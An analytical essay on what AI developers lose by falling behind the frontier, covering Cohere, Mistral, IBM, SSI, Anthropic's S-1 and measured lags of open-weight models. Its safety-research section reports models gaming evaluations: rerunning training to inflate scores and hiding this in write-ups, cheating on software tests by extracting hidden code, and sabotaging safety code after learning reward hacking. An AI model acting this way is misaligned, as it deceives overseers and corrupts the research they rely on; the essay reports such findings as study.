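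On September 16, 2026, Aleph Alpha signed an agreement to merge with Cohere. The combined company will use Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and Heidelberg will become a research centre. The Schwarz Group plans to invest €500 million and supply computing power through its cloud business. The deal reportedly values the combined company at $20 billion. It still needed regulators' approval when the companies signed.

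### Cohere, Mistral and IBM

| | What it sells | Typical buyers | Latest sales figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere (Canada) | Models that run on the customer's own machines, and a workplace assistant called North | Banks, governments | $240 million a year |
| Mistral (France) | Open-weight and private models, a chatbot, custom training, computing power | European manufacturers and banks, the French armed forces | More than $400 million a year in early 2026 |
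| IBM (United States) | Small open-weight models called Granite, software for managing AI, consulting | Large companies, many of them already IBM customers | $12.5 billion of AI business in total from mid-2023 to the end of 2025 |

These figures measure different things. Mistral's is a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. CFi.CN also calls Cohere's figure a run rate, but Deutscher treats it as revenue for 2025. IBM's includes signed contracts, most of them for consulting, so it is a poor measure of demand for Granite. With total revenue of about $67 billion in 2025, IBM could afford to give Granite away indefinitely.

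Cohere and Mistral are far smaller than the leaders. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). At that rate, Anthropic took in as much as Cohere's yearly revenue in less than three days.

None of the three was setting the frontier in late 2026. For Cohere and IBM, this is partly a choice. Cohere designed Command A, its main model of 2025, to run on two chips so that a bank that won't send its documents to an outside data centre can run the model in its own. The leading developers' best models need far more hardware, and those developers don't give customers copies.

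In its merger announcement, Cohere (2026) calls the new company a "transatlantic sovereign AI solution" and promises safeguards tied to digital sovereignty. Sovereignty here means that a country or company can keep using its AI on its own terms, whatever a foreign government or supplier decides. That is a reasonable goal, but it doesn't make anyone else's system safer.

### Safe Superintelligence

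Safe Superintelligence (SSI) tried to avoid needing customers. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. They planned to build one product, a safe superintelligence, and sell nothing before it was ready. Investors had put in about $3 billion by April 2025, when they valued the company at $32 billion.

The plan removes much of the commercial pressure to move quickly, because the company has no customers to lose. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that $3 billion goes further than it seems to, since bigger rivals use much of their computing power to serve customers. He also said he might change the plan, because the work could take a long time or because it would be valuable for people to see powerful AI in use.

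SSI still had to keep its investors and its staff. Meta reportedly tried to buy the company in 2025, and when that failed it hired Gross, who was then SSI's chief executive.

By the end of 2025 SSI had released no model and published almost nothing about its methods. None of its models were among the leaders in the autumn 2026 rankings, but those cover only models that outsiders can test, so its real position is unknown. By working in secret, SSI also gives up most of the ways a follower could reduce risk. Rivals can't copy a precaution they have never seen, and legislators can't cite it as proof that such a precaution is workable. SSI's approach therefore depends almost entirely on its own system being safe and arriving in time to matter.

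### What a company loses as it falls back

Customers who want the best model are the easiest to lose. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are six months old or less, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Anthropic wouldn't necessarily lose all of that revenue if it fell six months behind, because many customers were upgrading from one Claude to the next, and some would have stayed with the old one if nothing newer had come out.

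The third quarter of 2026 was a mild test of what happens when a developer seems to fall behind. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models went through a rough patch compared with its rivals' and that this probably held back sales. Quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter, by the figures in Hobart's *Understanding Anthropic* (2026), to 45% in the third, though revenue still rose from $11.6 billion to $16.8 billion. That rough patch lasted only a few months, and a company a year behind couldn't count on customers being as patient.

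Followers find it harder to keep their prices up. Hobart observes that an AI lab's reputation tends to rest on having either the best model or the cheapest one that is good enough. A follower has to be very efficient to be the cheapest, especially when anyone can download a decent open-weight model for free. The leaders are also cutting costs. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). If a job cost $10 with Opus 5, a follower charging the same would have to drop its price to about $6 to keep up, and to about $3.60 after another cut of the same size. This is presumably why companies off the frontier earn so much of their money from installation, support and guarantees.

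A follower earns less revenue, so it usually needs a patron to provide computing power. CFi.CN reports that the Schwarz Group, an investor in Cohere, is building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips. That is a lot for a company of Cohere's size, but it leaves Cohere dependent on the same company for money and chips. A safety-first developer would need a patron that cared about its safety work even when sales were poor.

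Researchers who want to work on the strongest systems may also leave. Inflection AI lost two founders and most of its staff to Microsoft within weeks. Such losses aren't inevitable. In August 2025, Cohere hired Joelle Pineau, who had led AI research at Meta. A smaller company can offer a senior researcher more authority than a leading company would, but it will find it harder to hire the dozens of less famous people who make large training runs work.

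The company keeps mainly its knowledge of how to make AI work inside a bank or a ministry, and the customers who have a reason to avoid the leading developers. Both can last for years. They could pay for a small safety team, but they don't give it the strongest models to study.

### Building on a rival's model

A company that no longer trains strong models can still sell other companies' models. Amazon offers competitors' models alongside its own on Bedrock, its service for renting models. Fortune (2026) quotes the analyst Dion Hinchcliffe, who thinks Amazon is losing the frontier race and so wouldn't suffer much if the leader had a setback. In October 2025, IBM agreed to put Claude into some of its programming tools.

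Such companies inherit the model-maker's safety choices. If IBM uses Claude over the internet, Anthropic decides what the model refuses to do, what records to keep and when to withdraw it. IBM can add its own filter, but it can't see everything that went into the training or delay a dangerous release. Rijo notes that Anthropic's filing lists changing usage limits and the retirement of old models as risks for customers. The supplier can also cut a customer off. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice.

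Open-weight models give the adapter more control, because nobody can take back a downloaded copy and the adapter can train it further to refuse dangerous requests. But the adapter is still building on someone else's data and training. If the original developer accidentally taught the model to deceive its overseers, the adapter might never find out, because it lacks the training records and may lack the people to investigate.

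A reseller can choose the most careful supplier and switch if another becomes more careful. If the reseller were as big as Amazon, its choice could reward good practice a little. A small firm's orders wouldn't change what a frontier developer does. If every strong model had the same flaw, the firm would also have nothing better to switch to.

### Whether buyers pay for precautions

Anthropic has the best evidence that safety attracts customers. Rijo reports that the company's filing presents Claude's written rules on safety and honesty as a reason businesses choose Claude, and 11,900 customers each bring in more than $100,000. But those customers were also buying some of the most capable models in the world, at a falling cost per task, so the sales don't show how many would have paid for the rules alone.

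Restricting how its models are used can also lose a developer a very large customer. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that other customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection because of the dispute. Anthropic could absorb the loss because most of its sales were elsewhere. A follower that depended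 on two or three governments might not survive a similar dispute with one of them.

Data protection, which this niche mainly sells, can conflict with precautions against misuse. When a model runs on the customer's own machines and sends nothing back, the developer can't notice that somebody is using it to plan an attack. It may also be unable to update the safeguards or withdraw the model. This matters little with a weak model, but it would matter much more if a follower's models became good enough to help with a biological weapon. Customers seem to dislike the alternative of letting the developer keep their data, since Mowshowitz lists data retention among the problems that hurt Anthropic in the third quarter.

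An insurer that charged careless developers higher premiums would give them a reason to be careful even if their customers didn't care. Insurers can reward precautions against smaller accidents this way, but they can't set proper premiums for losses too large for them to cover. Anthropic warns in the filing that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

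Governments could give AI developers a commercial reason to take precautions by attaching conditions to funding. Canada is already funding LawZero, and Deutscher cites a report in *The Globe and Mail* that a consortium backed by the Canadian government might invest $3 billion in Cohere. If it does, the government could require Cohere to run LawZero's monitor, or insist on tests for biological misuse, as a condition of the money. Few of Cohere's private customers would ask for such precautions.

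### What it would cost to return

A single large training run costs less than people tend to assume. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A chip like Nvidia's H100, running at 40% of its top speed, would take about 70 million hours to do 10²⁶ operations. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the run would cost roughly $140 million. Schwarz's planned 100,000 chips could finish it in about a month if they were all as fast as an H100 and did nothing else.

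So Cohere could probably pay for one such run, although it would use up more than half of a year's revenue at the latest figure. But it would first have to work out what to run. Leading developers spend heavily on experiments to find better methods and on the later stages of training, then repeat both a few months later. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final runs of models it released. Schwarz's investment and the possible $3 billion from Canada would total about $3.6 billion, less than OpenAI's estimated research computing bill for 2024, which now looks small.

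A follower can save money by reading published research and by training on a stronger model's answers. This helps it keep up, but it can't overtake the leaders just by imitating them.

Revenue from this niche therefore couldn't fund a return to the frontier, but investors might. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, CFi.CN reports, which is several times its yearly sales. Cohere's reported $20 billion valuation is more than 80 times its recurring revenue, and at that valuation it could raise $1 billion by selling a 5% stake. But investors who pay that much expect very fast growth, so a developer whose precautions had made it fall behind would be under pressure to drop them.

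A developer that has fallen behind needs money to return to the frontier, but money doesn't guarantee a return. Google returned in September 2026 after months behind, and it had an enormous search business to pay for the effort. Amazon is just as rich, but Hinchcliffe still thought it was losing.

### What Anthropic told investors about falling behind

Anthropic published its share-offering document, known as an S-1, on October 26, 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business, including several ways caution could cause the company to lose its position.

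In the most concrete example, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month while it strengthened its protection against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*. The company warned that safety measures may hurt its revenue growth and make its models improve more slowly than competitors'.

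*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) picks out two similar warnings. Anthropic told investors that the regulation it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors", and that regulators could use its disclosures to impose tougher requirements on it than on "less transparent competitors". A company that publishes its failures can therefore face tougher rules than one that hides them, which puts a careful developer at a disadvantage whether or not it sets the frontier.

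Lawyers list almost every conceivable danger in a document like this because investors may sue over any it leaves out. The warnings are good evidence that Anthropic sees a trade-off between caution and growth, but not of how large it thinks the trade-off is. Mowshowitz suspects that the company was trying to sound normal to investors and played down how much it would sacrifice for safety.

By November Anthropic had committed to spend $900.9 billion on infrastructure, EconoTimes reports, which is more than 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of sales. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion in October, about a seventh of the commitments. He also calculates that the business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, and attributes the reported loss of about $80 billion to an accounting rule that made Anthropic revalue some notes when its shares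 became more valuable. So it was in no immediate trouble. But it can pay these bills only if it keeps growing, and Azhar thinks we can't tell from the filing whether it can grow fast enough.

Cohere can stay in business on $240 million a year because it never committed to buying chips on the scale of a leading developer. Anthropic did, so it couldn't shrink to Cohere's size without breaking or renegotiating its contracts. A developer with commitments like these could also risk its survival if it lost its place at the frontier. It might try to sell the computing power it no longer needed, but the most likely buyers would be the rivals that had overtaken it.

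## What months ahead or behind are worth

A developer three months behind the frontier, unlike one three years behind, can study models almost as strong as the leaders', and one good release might bring it back. The best measurements of how far followers lag come from open-weight models, because anyone can test them as soon as they come out.

### Measuring the lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since the public could first use a closed model that scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, scored 337 on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level around September 1, 64 days before Kimi's developer released the weights on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to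 93 days, because no stronger open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since Kimi's release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day and shrinks only when a follower releases something better, so an average is more informative than the lag on any single date. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index, up from an earlier average of three.

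Followers are further behind in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a slightly shorter lag that summer. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, with closed models. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the lag had been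 six to ten months.

How far behind a model appears can depend more on the choice of test than on the date. On October 23, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi had scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, two points above GPT-6 Astra. Four days later Artificial Analysis changed its tests, and Kimi fell to 11 points below GPT-6 Astra. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate.

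All these methods also measure the lag from a closed model's public release, which may come months after its developer first had the model. In November, OpenAI's unreleased model seemed to be about ten weeks of progress ahead of its best public one. Adding that to Kimi's three months gives a lag of more than five months behind the best system in existence, although the two figures come from different measurements.

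These are also the best-placed followers. Cohere and LawZero, with their much smaller models, are further behind.

### Which safety research needs the strongest models

Researchers have made some of the most useful recent discoveries about misaligned AI by studying models that were far from the best. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then nine months old, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

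Other researchers soon produced the same effect in open-weight models with as few as half a billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. OpenAI then looked for the cause inside its own models and found that a few hundred harmless examples could largely undo the damage. So a leading developer did follow up on a finding that outsiders had made using an old model, at least when the finding concerned its own product.

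Other discoveries need a strong model but not a company that builds one. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a better training method. When the models got stuck, both repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would falsely inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all. This worrying discovery about dishonesty in AI research came from Epoch AI, which builds no frontier models.

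Outsiders can study a model more closely when its developer gives them special access. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it gave METR the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated on software tests more often than any public model it had tried in the same setup. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published, a constraint that a company studying its own model doesn't face.

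Some studies do need a developer's private equipment. In November 2025 Anthropic described an experiment in which its researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in environments the company uses to train Claude. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the other misbehaviour.

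Outsiders couldn't have run that exact experiment, because they don't have Anthropic's training environments. But a developer in fifth place has its own flawed environments and could run a very similar experiment. Its results would be most useful to the leaders if they trained their models in much the same way.

Only the leading developers can find out how the newest models behave before anybody else has them. In February 2026, only Anthropic could discover what its Mythos models could do to other people's software, and it had months to act on the discovery. If a new kind of deception appears first in an unreleased model, a follower will learn about it from the model's developer, an embedded evaluator or an accident.

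So Anthropic's claim that safety research needs frontier models is true of early warning but much weaker for other safety research. Amodei called the models of September 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matches Claude Fable 5.1, which was new when he wrote that. Anyone can now download a model of about that strength and study its internals, which outsiders can't do with Claude, and AISI says that some kinds of safety research require this access. A developer behind the frontier therefore has plenty to study, although models with equal test scores may misbehave in different ways.

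A developer that hopes to return to the frontier therefore doesn't need to hurry for the sake of its research, as long as it keeps its research team and enough computing power for experiments. It also has to accept that it will usually be studying problems the leading developers encountered months earlier.

### What the Mythos delay bought

Anthropic's clearest use of a lead came in the first half of 2026. It had its Mythos models by February and found that they were extremely good at breaking into software. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited it to selected partners for cyberdefence, in a programme called Project Glasswing. About fifty organisations took part, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. General release came in June.

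The partners used the time to look for flaws in their own products and in widely used free software. Anthropic reported in April that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them by then. The delay was useful to defenders because people still needed weeks or months to fix flaws that could now be found quickly.

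Meanwhile, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April. AISI considered GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, Mythos Preview scored 165, eight points more than GPT-5.4 and three more than GPT-5.5. The best score rose about two points a month from March, reaching 171 by October. At that pace, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI's public models fell from about four months of progress in March to about six weeks in April.

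This fits Amodei's reply to Calvin, reprinted by Mowshowitz, in which he says the delay probably used up much of a several-month lead. But OpenAI would presumably have released GPT-5.5 in April anyway. Anthropic gave up the chance to sell a much stronger model than anyone else's for roughly two months, and a slightly stronger one for two more. Its revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter, so it could afford the delay, though an earlier release would probably have brought in more.

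The public's gain is harder to estimate. AISI treats the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare, since a developer can't monitor a downloaded model or update its safeguards. In October, GLM-5.3 still scored five points below Mythos Preview. By this measure, defenders who got access to Mythos Preview in April had at least six months before anyone could download a model as good at hacking.

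They would have had much of that time even if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone in April, since the model's safeguards would have stopped some attackers. Restricting the model removed the risk that other attackers would get past those safeguards. That protection became less valuable after GPT-5.5 went on sale with nearly the same ability.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI limited how long it could hold the model back without losing sales. The leaders' joint lead over open-weight models gave defenders time to prepare, and Anthropic could use up its lead over OpenAI without shortening that time.

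A follower couldn't have done any of this. If a developer six months behind had offered its best model to Apple and Microsoft in February, the two companies would have found little with it that they couldn't already find with a public model. A developer that wants to give this kind of early warning has to return to the frontier or persuade a leader to give the warning.

### How much lead is left to spend

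The critic CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead when it would most want to stop and work on safety. That is a forecast and may be wrong, but the rankings support it. Evaluators couldn't agree in late November whether Anthropic or OpenAI was ahead, so Anthropic may have had no lead at all. A month would not have covered most of the delays that the company has already chosen or announced:

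| Delay | Length | What had to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos models, February to June 2026 | About four months | General sale |
| A new frontier model's first stage of training, disclosed in October 2026 | More than a month | Training |
| The model held back in November 2026 | Six weeks, perhaps longer | Release, and some use by employees |
| Planned wait before a frontier model helps to train later ones | Two weeks | Use in AI research |

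These delays reduce a lead in different ways. While Anthropic kept Mythos from customers, its own researchers could still use the models to build better ones, so the company lost sales but not necessarily technical progress. Postponing a training run directly slows technical progress. When Anthropic did this, it improved its security but gave rivals an extra month.

If CA23 is right, only the two-week wait is shorter than Anthropic's lead. Anthropic could still wait longer, but it would have to accept second place or persuade its rivals to wait too. It has been in second place several times in 2026 without disaster. Falling a month behind is probably less serious for a company than "losing the lead" sounds, provided it can catch up again.

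Faster progress also changes what a month is worth. If AI research runs at twice its old speed, a rival makes two months of progress at the old rate during a one-month pause. The safety team gains as much only if AI speeds up its work equally. Owen and Bye's results suggest it may not, because people had to check everything the models reported. Checking is a large part of safety research, and a team that can't trust its AI assistants will get less done each month than a team that only needs a higher score.

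This makes short precautions much safer than long ones for a developer planning a comeback. It could take several two-week or six-week delays and recover from each, but it might never recover from a year's delay.

### Whether a small lead grows

People who expect a small lead to become permanent usually argue that the developer with the best AI will use it to do research, which will produce a better AI that does better research. In their view, a follower with weaker AI improves more slowly, so the gap widens every month until the follower no longer matters.

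METR studied AI research from inside Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, who thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

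A small experiment suggests how much a weaker AI could hold a follower back. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about four months earlier. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training program run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The advantage across a whole research programme would probably be smaller, because this was a single task of a kind that suits AI well.

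Whether the gap widens depends on when the follower speeds up. Suppose a follower is six months behind on the day that AI doubles the leader's speed, and that progress had been steady until then. One year later, the position would be:

| When the follower's speed doubles | Lag in time | Gap in ability, as months of progress at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
| On the same day as the leader's | 3 months | 6 |
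| Once its own models are as good as the leader's were that day | 6 months | 12 |
| Never | 9 months | 18 |

In the middle row, the follower takes the same path as the leader, six months later. Its lag in months never changes, but each month now contains twice as much progress. A steady lag like the one Epoch AI measured can therefore hide a growing gap in ability. If the leader reaches a dangerous level of capability within those six months, the follower will arrive too late to affect how the leader handles the danger, even though the follower hasn't slowed down.

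The top row is possible because followers can use other developers' models. Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale in June, and a rival's engineers could pay to use it, within its terms of use. The gap widens most when the leaders keep their best models to themselves. They might do this to protect a lead or, as Anthropic did with Mythos, because the models are dangerous. Withholding a model to protect the public from hackers can therefore make it harder for a careful follower to catch up.

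### Evidence against a quick runaway

Owen and Bye's experiment is also the best test of whether AI could do AI research alone in 2026. They compared the two models' inventions with a recent method called SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but this fell to 15% after accounting for how much the method slowed training. GPT-5.6 Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's invention didn't improve performance.

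SDPO was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but both still fell short of the original result. Astra did best by rebuilding part of the method without mentioning where it came from, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and stopped after several failed experiments. The models evidently had trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying out the research.

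This is one task, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better at it than models from a year earlier would have. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since. The result is also compatible with METR's, because an assistant that writes code and runs experiments can double a team's speed without being able to replace it. In autumn 2026 the leaders had AI that made their researchers faster, but the self-sustaining loop that would leave followers permanently behind had not clearly begun.

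Followers' results fit this too. If AI research had already made small leads permanent, Google should not have been able to catch up again. Google's best model scored 157 on Epoch AI's general index in early September. In October, Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, three points below the leaders, and Google took first place on another index later that month. METR calculated a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers, compared with 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone. This difference might mean that Anthropic was pulling away, but METR suggests less dramatic explanations, such as Anthropic having understated its earlier scores. OpenAI was also still level with Anthropic in November.

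Google had its own chips, thousands of researchers and probably strong unreleased models throughout, so its return is weak evidence about Cohere's chances. A smaller developer would need a patron, and it would also need the leaders to keep selling models nearly as good as the ones they use themselves. That seemed possible in December 2026, but it would become doubtful if the leaders' best models could do research unaided, because each leader would then have a strong reason to keep them to itself.

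The timing matters more for a careful developer than for most, since it may choose to fall behind and return once its precautions are ready. If Mowshowitz's extrapolation is right, a developer that left the frontier in December 2026 and planned to return a year later would be trying to catch up just when that became hardest. If Owen and Bye's results are the better guide, it would face much the same task as Google, and money would be the main obstacle.
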